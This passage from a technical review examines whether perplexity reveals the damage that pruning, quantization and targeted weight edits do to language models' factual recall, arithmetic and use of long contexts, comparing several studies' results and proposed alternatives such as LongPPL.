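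Another problem with the function tests is that a model can score well above zero by guessing. With two labels, guessing gives 50%. If the intact models average 65%, a relative drop of 5% is 3.25 points, or more than a fifth of their 15-point advantage over guessing. If they average less than about 52.6%, a model that has lost the ability entirely and only guesses will still be within the limit. In closed-book tests, guessing earns almost nothing, so a 5% drop removes only about 5% of the advantage over guessing.

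To check whether the functions were so easy that even a badly damaged model could learn them, Jin and colleagues lengthened the lists from four numbers to eight and sixteen. With sixteen, even the intact models scored close to chance. With eight, the limit rose from 60% to 80%, a sparsity at which LLaMA-13B's perplexity is 59.9. They take this as evidence that the ability is robust. But we would also expect the limit to rise if the intact models were only a little better than guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. The same doubt applies to the comparison of unpruned models, in which OPT-30B and OPT-1.3B differed by at most 1.8 points on the three kinds of function. Size may hardly matter for this ability, or the tests may hardly distinguish good models from bad ones.

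### Every test requires both kinds of knowledge

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that no task completely isolates either ability. A closed-book question still requires the model to use the prompt, since it must read the question and follow the solved example, and an open-book question still requires the vocabulary and grammar it learned in training.

This matters less for the main result than it may seem. A model that could no longer process questions would fail both tests, and the open-book prompt is longer and presumably harder to process. So if closed-book accuracy falls while open-book accuracy does not, a general failure to process prompts is an unlikely cause. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because a model that passed only the closed-book test might be unable to use passages or might just be unable to process long prompts.

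### How forgetting can raise an overriding score

In the overriding test, a stored fact is an obstacle. If an intervention removes the fact, the model may find it easier to follow the passage, and its score may rise even though it reads no better than before. A simple model shows how. Let m be the share of questions that the model answers from memory whatever the passage says, and r the share of the remaining questions on which it reads the answer correctly. If all the remembered answers are true, and altered passages are as easy to read as the originals, then

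open-book score = m + (1 − m) · r

overriding score = (1 − m) · r

Suppose (with invented numbers) that pruning lowers m from 0.20 to 0.05 and r from 0.80 to 0.75. The open-book score falls from 84% to 76%, but the overriding score rises from 64% to 71%, even though the pruned model is worse at reading the prompt.

The difference between the two scores for the same questions is m, so a researcher who had both scores could separate the two effects. In the experiment by Neeman and colleagues, the scores of 79.3% and 66.8% give an m of about 12.5% and an r of about 76%. This value of m probably overestimates the role of memory, since altered passages are somewhat harder to read. Jin and colleagues report no such breakdown, so their 70% limit for overriding may include some benefit from forgetting.

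There are signs that this happens. Longpre and colleagues measured how often a model falls back on memory with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

The ratio covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. As T5 models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from less than 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training. Larger models answered from memory more often, so a small OPT model may do well on DisentQA partly because it has less memorized knowledge to override.

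A falling ratio after pruning would not show whether the model had become better at reading the passage. According to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), the ratio is uninformative when a model may never have known the original answer. The same is true when pruning has removed that answer. The ratio also omits answers that are neither original nor substituted, which would be the clearest sign that the model could no longer read the passage. If substituted answers replace the original ones, the model can still read, but if other answers replace them, it has lost the fact and has not begun to use the passage instead.

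A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't use passages, either. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often. Training on passages that are often irrelevant may teach a model to ignore them, and an intervention could change that tendency without affecting the model's ability to recall facts or to use passages.

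Forgetting doesn't easily explain every gain from pruning. LLaMA-13B improved by 3.5% on the open-book version of NaturalQuestions, where a stored true answer could only have helped. The model may have lost some wrong answers, or it may have relied more on the passage. Jin and colleagues investigated a similar gain on two function tasks, in which LLaMA models classified lists by whether they were sorted and whether they contained an even number. They compared each answer with the model's answer when the prompt contained no examples. As accuracy rose, the pruned models' answers often moved away from this default, so a model's preference for certain answers can reduce accuracy even when there is no fact to recall. The researchers suggest that pruning may strengthen the influence of the prompt, but they did not test this.

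### Why recall might fail first

Jin and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because independent facts can't share parameters, so the number of parameters needed to store them grows in proportion to the number of facts. Learning from examples may need far fewer, because one general procedure could serve many tasks. They suggest something like gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in training, which the model would carry out internally as it reads the examples. They tested neither half of the conjecture and leave that to future work.

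One of their perplexity results fits the idea that weights have limited storage. LLaMA-13B trained on about 77 tokens per parameter and OPT-13B on about 14, so LLaMA-13B has probably packed more information into the same number of weights. Pruning 60% of the weights raised perplexity by 52% in LLaMA-13B and by 19% in OPT-13B. But perplexity doesn't measure recall, and the two model families differ in other ways.

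The researchers also say that a relatively small fraction of the weights is responsible for in-context learning. Their results support the weaker claim that 30–40% of the weights are enough for it. SparseGPT also adjusted the weights it kept, and a different 30–40% might have worked just as well. One could test the storage conjecture directly by training models of the same size on different numbers of facts and then pruning them. If the conjecture is right, the models trained on fewer facts should withstand more pruning before their recall declines.

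## Factual recall and what perplexity shows of its loss

Like Jin and colleagues, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that pruned models lose facts early. Their paper, *Compressing LLMs*, introduced LLM-KICK, a benchmark for finding damage that perplexity misses. They tested three sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared. They pruned it by magnitude, with Wanda and with SparseGPT, and did not retrain it afterwards. A compressed model counted as "matching" on a task if its score was no more than 5% below the original's.

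For recall they used FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers people had checked against the Freebase database. One question asks which Shakespeare play lies behind the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The prompt ends with "The answer is", and the model has to write the title itself. The other tests gave the model more help or asked for something looser:

| Test | What the model receives | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
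|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | A question | 20–25% |
| MMLU | A question and four options | 20–40% |
| TriviaQA | A question and retrieved text | About 40% (7B), 50% (13B) |
| Open-ended conversation, rated by GPT-4 | A request, then a follow-up | About 25% |

Every pruning method had failed on FreebaseQA by 30–35% sparsity, but perplexity did not change significantly until 45–60%. These limits are close to those in Jin and colleagues' study, where closed-book TriviaQA failed above 30% and the open-book version above 50%. The two results are not fully independent, because FreebaseQA takes some of its questions from TriviaQA and Vicuna is derived from LLaMA.

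Jaiswal and colleagues applied the 5% limit to task scores but not to perplexity. They judged the newer methods against magnitude pruning, which raises perplexity so much that smaller rises look negligible. In Jin and colleagues' measurements, the perplexity of LLaMA-13B had hardly changed at 30% sparsity but was 18% higher at 50%. The contrast between perplexity and recall is therefore convincing at 30%, where FreebaseQA scores already fail the 5% limit, and weaker at 50%.

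The wrong answers help explain the contrast, because the compressed models wrote fluent, coherent sentences with false content. Asked about the man behind The Chipmunks, one model answered "David Sarge" and described him as the founder of a virtual property company. When the prompt included a page about the film, the answer was "Dave Seville". A good model might have written nearly every word of the false answer in the same position, so averaging over tokens would dilute the error.

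Jaiswal and colleagues also pruned Vicuna-13B by 46%, which left it with about as many weights as Vicuna-7B. Its accuracy on MMLU was 46.3% with SparseGPT, 45.3% with Wanda and 31.7% with magnitude pruning, against 46.7% for the intact 7B model. These results fit Jin and colleagues' conjecture that knowledge needs a certain number of parameters, though MMLU also tests problem-solving.

### Removing the directions that few texts use

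Pruning half a model's weights disturbs nearly everything at once. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower change. The researchers wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, from reciting passages of that data word for word, so they removed the parts of certain weight matrices that matter least to the average text.

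Their guide was curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when one moves the weights in a given direction. The edit has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At each matrix W, record the vector a that goes in and the gradient g, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in each number that comes out.
2. Average over all positions to get two matrices, A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ]. A method called K-FAC approximates the curvature of the loss for the whole of W from these two.
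3. Find the eigenvectors of both: vⱼ for A, with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ for G, with eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pair defines one direction in the space of possible weights, uᵢvⱼᵀ, and its curvature is about λᵢμⱼ.
4. Rewrite W as a sum over these directions, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Rank the directions by λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest and add up what remains.

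If the eigenvalues of G were 3 and 1 and those of A were 4 and 1, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is exactly 60% of the total of 20, so the edit would keep that one direction and delete the other three. Merullo and colleagues searched for the layers where the edit best suppressed recitation, then applied it to the matrices that feed the neurons in layers 23, 24 and 25.

Memorized text lies in the flat directions, even though earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized passage is sharply curved. A small change to the right weights spoils a passage the model has memorized exactly, but the sharp directions differ from passage to passage, so averaging over many passages dilutes their curvature. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every token, and another has a curvature of 100 for one token in 10,000 and 0 for the others. Their average curvatures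 are 1 and 0.01. Directions that every text uses therefore rank above those that serve a single passage.

The same dilution occurs earlier, when the edit selects which directions to delete. In the approximation behind Optimal Brain Damage, deleting a direction raises the average loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². So the edit tends to delete directions whose removal barely raises the average loss, which makes it close to a worst case for perplexity as a measure of damage. Perplexity on held-out text still rose by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, presumably because the edit deletes so many directions at once.

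The damage to particular abilities was very uneven:

| Ability | Share of the intact model's score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

Editing the model lowered its accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The page did not help the intact model, which did slightly better without it, but it restored about half of the edited model's lost accuracy. The arithmetic errors could be just as specific. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

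Any researcher would have seen from a 20% rise in perplexity that something was wrong with the model, but not that the damage was to factual recall and arithmetic rather than logic or reading.

### Three edits with similar perplexity

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others, adjusting all three to reach similar perplexity. BalancedSubnet removes feed-forward weights whose removal raises the loss on memorized passages but not on other text, so it needs examples of what to forget. The other edit splits matrices in layer 21 into components and drops the smallest. The table includes results for 512 famous quotations, none of which were used as examples of what to forget. A quotation counts as recalled only if the model completes its last eight tokens exactly.

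| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Perplexity | Rise | Quotations completed | TriviaQA | PopQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 19.04 | | 99.9% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| Curvature edit | 22.84 | 20% | 16.1% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| BalancedSubnet | 23.59 | 24% | 60.0% | 76.6% | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| Smallest components | 22.49 | 18% | 17.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

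PopQA is another set of closed-book questions, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems. BalancedSubnet had the highest, and therefore worst, perplexity of the three, but it kept nearly four times as many quotations as the curvature edit. It also kept almost all of its recall, losing 1.4 points on TriviaQA compared with 13.2 for the curvature edit.

BalancedSubnet damaged the model in other ways. Given the opening of a memorized passage, the model often wrote "measure measure measure" until it reached the length limit. Such failures may account for part of its higher perplexity. With the Wikipedia page in the prompt, it also scored slightly lower than the curvature edit (70.8% against 72.0%), though a gap that small could be noise. Under looser scoring that also counted completions at least 75% similar to the original, BalancedSubnet still reproduced far more quotations than the curvature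 edit (79.0% against 23.8%).

One general measure did distinguish BalancedSubnet from the other two edits. It compares the ten tokens that the altered and intact models rank highest at each position, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97, and the other two both scored 0.91. This is consistent with the argument for measuring distance from the intact model instead of perplexity, but three edits are too few to establish a rule.

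The result was similar but milder on the smaller OLMo-2 1B. BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity, 25.41, and again kept the most quotations, 57.0%. The curvature edit and the removal of small components had almost equal perplexities, 26.53 and 26.94, but the curvature edit kept 27.7% of the quotations and the removal of small components kept 39.6%.

### Why rare facts are exposed

Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact and found that the curvature edit harmed recall of some much more than others. Accuracy changed by at most a few points on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers, which are among the most frequent facts in training text. It fell by 78% on companies' chief executives, which are among the least frequent.

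The ordering by frequency is only rough. It comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, and it ranks how regular the model's representation of each kind of fact is, which tends to increase with frequency. Some kinds of fact are also easier to guess than others. A model that has forgotten a country's largest city can name its best-known one and will often be right, but it has no similar way to guess the name of a company's chief executive. Some of the 78% may therefore reflect how hard the answers are to guess.

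However, the facts that Sathyanarayanan and Xu's quantized models lost were also mostly obscure. Rounding disturbs every weight, so edits that target flat directions can't be the only changes that make models lose rare facts.

At least three things could contribute. The first is that rare facts may depend on weights that little else uses. Merullo and colleagues found some direct support for this by measuring how strongly different texts activated each direction before any editing. Trivia questions and simple sums relied more on the flat directions than ordinary text did, while questions that supplied the necessary fact relied on them less. The damage after editing matched this pattern. This doesn't prove that the flat directions store facts as separate items, and the researchers allow that some of them may instead be used for precise calculation.

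Methods that choose what to remove by averaging over a sample of text also have little chance of protecting a rare fact. If a fact comes up once in every 100 million tokens, a sample of 20 million has about an 18% chance of including it. When the sample doesn't include it, a weight that serves only that fact looks useless. The text used to measure perplexity is usually far shorter, so it is even less likely to include the fact, and the score will usually miss the loss.

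Finally, a model may recall a rare fact by only a narrow margin. For example, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the best wrong answer 0.35, compared with 0.90 and 0.05 for a famous fact. An intervention that lowers the log-probability of each right answer by 0.1 and raises that of the best wrong answer by 0.1 would make the wrong answer more likely than the right one for the rare fact, but not for the famous one. In that case the weights may still hold the rare fact, even though the model now ranks a wrong answer above it.

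Only the first of these explanations requires facts to be stored in their own weights. The third would hold even if every fact were spread over the whole network, and it is probably the simplest explanation in the case of quantization.

### A benchmark in which knowledge survives

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *UNICOMP* (2026). They compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. Across more than 40 datasets, they found that compression largely preserved factual recall but damaged multi-step reasoning much more, a pattern they called a "knowledge bias". After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 83.7% of its knowledge score and 40.2% of its reasoning score.

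Each score is an average of ratios between the compressed and the intact model. The ratios ignore guessing, and the knowledge tests are all multiple-choice. The last column below corrects for that by comparing only the points above what guessing would earn:

| Test | Answer | Intact | Pruned | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One of four | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
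| ARC-Challenge | One of four | 53.5% | 45.0% | 84% | 70% |
| ARC-Easy | One of four | 77.7% | 68.2% | 88% | 82% |
| HellaSwag | One of four | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| PIQA | One of two | 80.7% | 76.0% | 94% | 85% |
| GPQA-Diamond | One of four | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | None |
| GSM8K | Written | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | Written | 30.2% | 7.6% | 25% | 25% |

The knowledge score, which combines the top five tests, drops from 84% to 72% with the correction. Two of the five have little to do with facts that one could look up. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a scene, and PIQA tests whether it can choose a sensible way to do an everyday task. MMLU is the closest to a test of stored facts, and "largely preserved" is too generous a description of the pruned model's result there, because it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

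Reasoning still fared worse than knowledge after the correction. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had made reasoning look less damaged than it was, because a model that scored 33.3% when intact would keep 75% of that score by guessing. But the two reasoning tests with written answers are both mathematical, and the model has to get every step right. Suppose an intact model performs each step correctly 98% of the time and a pruned one 90%. The score would fall from 98% to 90% on a test with one step per question, but from 82% to 35% on a test with ten. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in this way in quantized models. This would make a reasoning score more sensitive than a knowledge score even if an intervention had weakened both abilities equally.

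They think the bias arose because researchers have long chosen compression methods by their scores on tests like MMLU, and so have tuned them to preserve what those tests measure. To support this, they calibrated SparseGPT with mathematics and science problems instead of web text. Accuracy after pruning rose from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU. The gain on MMLU is hard to reconcile with the idea that the usual methods already favour knowledge. It also means that removing half the weights doesn't necessarily cause as large a loss as is usually seen on MMLU, since the better-calibrated model had also lost half its weights.

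Perplexity did reflect some of the damage in these experiments. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 5.61 to 8.61 with Wanda and to 7.73 with SparseGPT, and SparseGPT also did better on MMLU. With GPTQ at 4 bits, perplexity rose only to 5.75 and MMLU accuracy stayed at 61.4%, but the score on MATH-500 fell from 30.2% to 19.8%.

### Neurons removed from Llama 3.2

Knowledge and perplexity also worsened together in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025), a study of structured pruning that deleted whole feed-forward neurons from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights. Martra scored a neuron by adding the largest weight in each set to the absolute value of the smallest, then summing the two results. For example, if one set runs from −0.3 to 0.5 and the other from −0.2 to 0.2, the score is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Martra removed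 the lowest-scoring neurons first, without using any calibration text.

The results for the 3B model were as follows. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check.

| Neurons removed | WikiText perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.26 | 56.1% | 26.8% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 11.88 | 43.3% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 15.86 | 29.1% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 23.35 | 23.1% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
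| 40% | 42.18 | 25.9% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 162.47 | 25.9% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

With a tenth of the neurons removed, perplexity had risen by 28% and the model had lost 41% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. Anyone relying on perplexity would have seen that the model was damaged. But the two measures moved together only briefly. By 30%, the model was guessing on MMLU and had no advantage left to lose, while perplexity went on rising to seventeen times its original value.

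Martra takes the rise in the IFEval column as a sign that pruning separates two kinds of ability, and suggests that neurons with a narrow range of weights mainly store facts. The rise is weak evidence for this, because these are base models that were not trained to follow instructions, and the intact 3B model obeyed fewer than one in ten. A damaged model may also satisfy some instructions by accident, for example by writing less. In the 1B version that was trained to follow instructions, the score fell from 36.4% to 14.6% when 40% of the neurons were removed, close to the base model's 15.2% at the same level of pruning. Martra infers that pruning had removed what the extra training had added.

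The results on yes-or-no questions about short passages are evidence against a clean division between facts and everything else. The 3B model's score fell from 72.9% to 50.5% after the first tenth of the neurons was removed, and then to 39.7% with further pruning. A score that far below one half suggests that the model had begun to favour one of the two answers, so it isn't good evidence about reading, but it isn't a sign of robustness either. Scores can also rise without the model getting better. On the version of TruthfulQA that spreads credit over several true and false statements, the 3B model's score rose from 39.2% to 45.7% as pruning increased. Its score did not improve on the version with a single correct answer, and Martra attributes the rise to flatter probabilities, not to greater truthfulness.

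The pattern also depends on which neurons are removed. Martra tried three other ways of scoring neurons on the 1B model, and with each of them, removing 10% severely damaged the model. In the mildest case, WikiText perplexity rose by 385%, compared with 54% for the method the study adopted.

### Which conflicts are real

The table compares the measured cases. For multiple-choice tests, the last column gives the share of the model's advantage over guessing that was lost. The Llama-3.1-8B rows are approximate because the perplexities may come from the base model and the MMLU scores from the instruction-tuned version.

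| Study and intervention | Rise in perplexity | Test of facts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Rad and colleagues, GPTQ at 4 bits | 2% | MMLU | 0% |
| Merullo and colleagues, curvature edit | 20% | TriviaQA, written | 17% |
| Merullo and colleagues, BalancedSubnet | 24% | TriviaQA, written | 2% |
| Martra, 10% of neurons | 28% | MMLU | 41% |
| Von Rad and colleagues, SparseGPT at 50% | 38% | MMLU | 36% |
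| Von Rad and colleagues, Wanda at 50% | 53% | MMLU | 57% |

Put this way, the results of the pruning studies by von Rad and colleagues and by Martra hardly disagree about knowledge. Both found a large loss on MMLU and a large rise in perplexity. But the rows give no fixed ratio for converting a rise in perplexity into a loss of knowledge. A perplexity rise of between 20% and 30% went with the loss of 2%, 17% or 41% of the measured knowledge, depending on the intervention, model and test.

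The studies seem to disagree about reasoning mostly because they use the word for different tasks. Von Rad and colleagues measured reasoning largely through mathematics, which Merullo and colleagues also found to be more fragile than recall. The reasoning that survived the curvature edit involved true and false statements or the order of objects, and required no arithmetic. Martra's 3B model also lost slightly more on GSM8K (47%) than on MMLU (41%) in the first step. All three studies are compatible with the view that recall suffers, arithmetic suffers at least as much, and other kinds of reasoning may be unharmed.

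Results on instruction-following do conflict, but the evidence that pruning harms it is stronger. It fell in the pruned Llama-3.1-8B, in Vicuna beyond about 25% sparsity and in Martra's own instruction-trained model. It rose only in models that could barely follow instructions before pruning.

How much knowledge a model appears to retain depends heavily on the answer format. Jaiswal and colleagues found that when Vicuna's weights were stored in 8 bits, it lost 8–10% of its score on FreebaseQA, where it had to write the answer, while the 7B model's loss on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed within the 5% limit. The curvature edit reduced OLMo-2's accuracy on PopQA by a quarter but lowered its score on multiple-choice history questions only from 34.7% to 33.1%. A model can therefore keep most of its score on multiple-choice benchmarks even when it can no longer produce much of the knowledge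 they test unprompted.

After Wanda pruned half its weights, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and 87% of its score on GSM8K, far more than Llama-3.1-8B kept under the same treatment. Either pruning damages Qwen's factual recall less, or a test that required written answers would have revealed the loss. A separate truthfulness score, which includes written answers from memory, stayed at 94% of the unpruned model's. But von Rad and colleagues combine those answers with tests of hallucination and of the tendency to agree with the user, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

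## Use of the prompt and what perplexity shows of its loss

After Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2, including a Wikipedia page in the prompt restored about half of the recall the model had lost. Adding text to the prompt helps only if the model can still find the right words among hundreds or thousands of others and use them where they are needed. Perplexity is a weak test of this ability too, because predicting most tokens in ordinary text doesn't require it.

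A sentence late in a novel might read, "The letter came from Margaret, and he put it in his pocket." Someone who opened the book at this page could guess most of the words about as well as someone who had read from the start. Only "Margaret" depends on an earlier chapter, in which she promised to write. A model that could no longer use text from that far back would predict "Margaret" much worse and the other eleven words about as well as before.

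*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adapted LLaMA2-7B, which can read about 4,000 tokens, to longer texts. On books, the version with the lowest perplexity scored 6.32 with about 4,000 tokens of context and 5.79 with 32,000. If this model lost access to everything more than 4,000 tokens back but was otherwise undamaged, its perplexity would therefore rise by only 9%, slightly less than the rise from round-to-nearest in the financial tests. On mathematical texts, it would rise by 17%, from 2.54 to 2.98.

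### Low perplexity without distant text

When developers began extending context windows beyond 100,000 tokens, they often cited low perplexity on long books as evidence that their models could use that much text. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three such models on books in chunks of 76,000 tokens. They also asked the models to summarize meetings, answer questions about stories, and find one entry in a list of 3,200 people and the names of their cats.

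By the formula in their appendix, the figures they report as perplexity are mean log losses. The table adds the exponentials.

| Model | Mean log loss | Perplexity | Summaries | Story questions | Cat's name found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B | 1.878 | 6.54 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA-7B | 2.002 | 7.40 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B | 2.069 | 7.92 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 38.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, last 4,000 tokens only | 1.935 | 6.92 | | | |

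YaRN had the best perplexity but almost never found the cat's name. Hu and colleagues conclude that perplexity is uncorrelated with the understanding of long text, but three models are too few to establish this.

Their result for LLaMA2 is more informative. The model predicted the books better than two of the long-context models, although it never saw more than 4,000 tokens at a time. The scoring favoured it slightly, because the other models had less than 4,000 tokens of context at the start of each chunk, but this affected only about one token in nineteen. The models also differ in their training, so LLaMA2 may be better at predicting books from nearby words. Even so, its result shows that a model can achieve a low perplexity on a long book without using distant text.

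*Giraffe* (2023) describes a similar weakness. Perplexity rose sharply when a text was too long for a model to handle, but within the usable length it was less sensitive than a retrieval task to declines in how well the model used the context.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to the averaging. They used LongEval, a test in which the model has to find a number in a long list of lines and report it in a set sentence. They calculated perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the answer:

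| Model and prompt length | Correct answers | Perplexity of the number | Perplexity of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 2,000 tokens | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B, 28,000 tokens | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B, 2,000 tokens | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B, 28,000 tokens | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

As the prompt grew longer, CLEX's correct answers fell by more than two-thirds. Its perplexity on the number nearly doubled, while its perplexity on the other tokens rose by 1%.

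Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. An evaluator, which is a separate and capable model, predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last K tokens. Write p₀ for the evaluator's probabilities. The gain from distant text is

gain(xᵢ) = ln p₀(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) − ln p₀(xᵢ | last K tokens)

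A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

gain(xᵢ) > 2 and ln p₀(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) > −2

A token qualifies if the distant text raises its probability more than 7.4-fold (a gain of 2 nats) and the resulting probability exceeds 0.135. If "Margaret" goes from 0.02 to 0.60, it gains 3.4 nats and qualifies. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 gains 3.9 nats but fails the second condition, because the evaluator can hardly predict it even with the whole text. A token that goes from 0.50 to 0.90 gains only 0.6 nats, so it fails the first.

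LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test, calculated on the set S of key tokens alone:

LongPPL = exp( −(1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Fang and colleagues applied it to nine models, using 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with K set to 4,096 and Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator. They correlated the results with scores on LongEval and two broader sets of long-context tasks. A good measure should correlate with these scores at close to −1.

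| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL without the second condition | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The result holds with a much smaller evaluator, Llama-3.1-8B, which gave correlations of −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. The second condition is essential, presumably because a few tokens that no model can predict have losses large enough to dominate the average.

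Differences between the nine models' tokenizers, rather than distant text, may explain part of ordinary perplexity's failure here, because a larger vocabulary tends to raise perplexity per token. The two Qwen models, Phi-3-small and Yi have much larger vocabularies than the other five models. They also have the four highest perplexities, from 4.97 to 5.42, compared with 3.67 to 4.47 for the others. Tokenizer differences affect LongPPL to some extent too, but the comparison makes ordinary perplexity look worse than it would among altered copies of one model.

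In the government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from the long context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that when the context doubled, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict in almost all settings, and that this share was always larger than the share that became harder. Both results can hold because the second counts a token as easier even if its probability rises only from 0.500 to 0.501. Distant text can make many tokens slightly easier to predict and a few much easier, and the answer to a question about the text is likely to depend on those few.

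When LongPPL is used to measure damage, the key tokens have to be selected with the intact model or another capable one. When Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own, seven of the nine scored between 1.64 and 1.68, and the measure lost its value. This happens because of the second condition. A damaged model that can no longer predict "Margaret" would give the name a low probability, which would remove it from the set and keep the failure out of the score. The text also has to be long enough. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that estimates from texts with fewer than ten key tokens were often unstable and sometimes extremely high.

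### When ordinary perplexity works

Lu and colleagues judged ordinary perplexity more favourably. They compared ten ways of extending the context of the same LLaMA2-7B model, using the same training text for every method that needed training. The table gives perplexity on books at 32,000 tokens. The needle test measures how well a model finds a sentence hidden in a long text, and the RULER score is an average over thirteen tasks, here also at 32,000 tokens.

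| Method | Perplexity | Needle | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-32K | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.2 |
| Position interpolation | 5.85 | 42.1 | 57.7 |
| YaRN | 5.85 | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| NTK-64K | 5.93 | 69.1 | 60.0 |
| Self-Extend | 6.11 | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite | 6.71 | 23.9 | 12.3 |
| Landmark Attention | 8.13 | 50.9 | 13.6 |
| LongLoRA | 9.89 | 20.3 | 3.5 |
| NTK without training | 14.52 | 18.8 | 0.7 |

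Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between perplexity and score is about −0.81 for the needle test and −0.84 for RULER. Lu and colleagues suggest, probably correctly, that earlier studies missed the connection because they compared models that differed in too many ways. But most of the correlation comes from the methods that did badly on everything. Among the five with perplexities below 6, RULER scores range from 37 to 60, and the method with the highest perplexity has the best score. Position interpolation and YaRN have the same perplexity, but their scores differ by 21 points. With compressed models, perplexity also identified the badly damaged copies but ranked the nearly intact ones poorly.

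LM-Infinite is the most relevant of the ten because it resembles an ablation. It leaves the weights alone but restricts attention to the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, cutting off everything in between. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the text from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's perplexity improved slightly, from 6.30 to 6.25, while its RULER score fell from 81.1 to 30.0. RULER gets harder with length, but NTK-32K's score fell only from 86.6 to 77.8. Perplexity in this case did not reveal that the model had lost access to part of its prompt.

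In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), researchers gave Llama-2-7B arithmetic problems longer than the texts it had trained on. Position interpolation, which squeezes the position numbers into the range seen in training, reduced perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39. The researchers warn that lower perplexity need not mean the model reasons successfully over the long context, so perplexity can overstate how well the repair worked.

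*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) credits both Lu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues with re-establishing perplexity as a measure of long-context ability, but their findings support different measures. Lu and colleagues defend ordinary perplexity for comparisons within one base model, while Fang and colleagues found it almost useless across models and replaced it.

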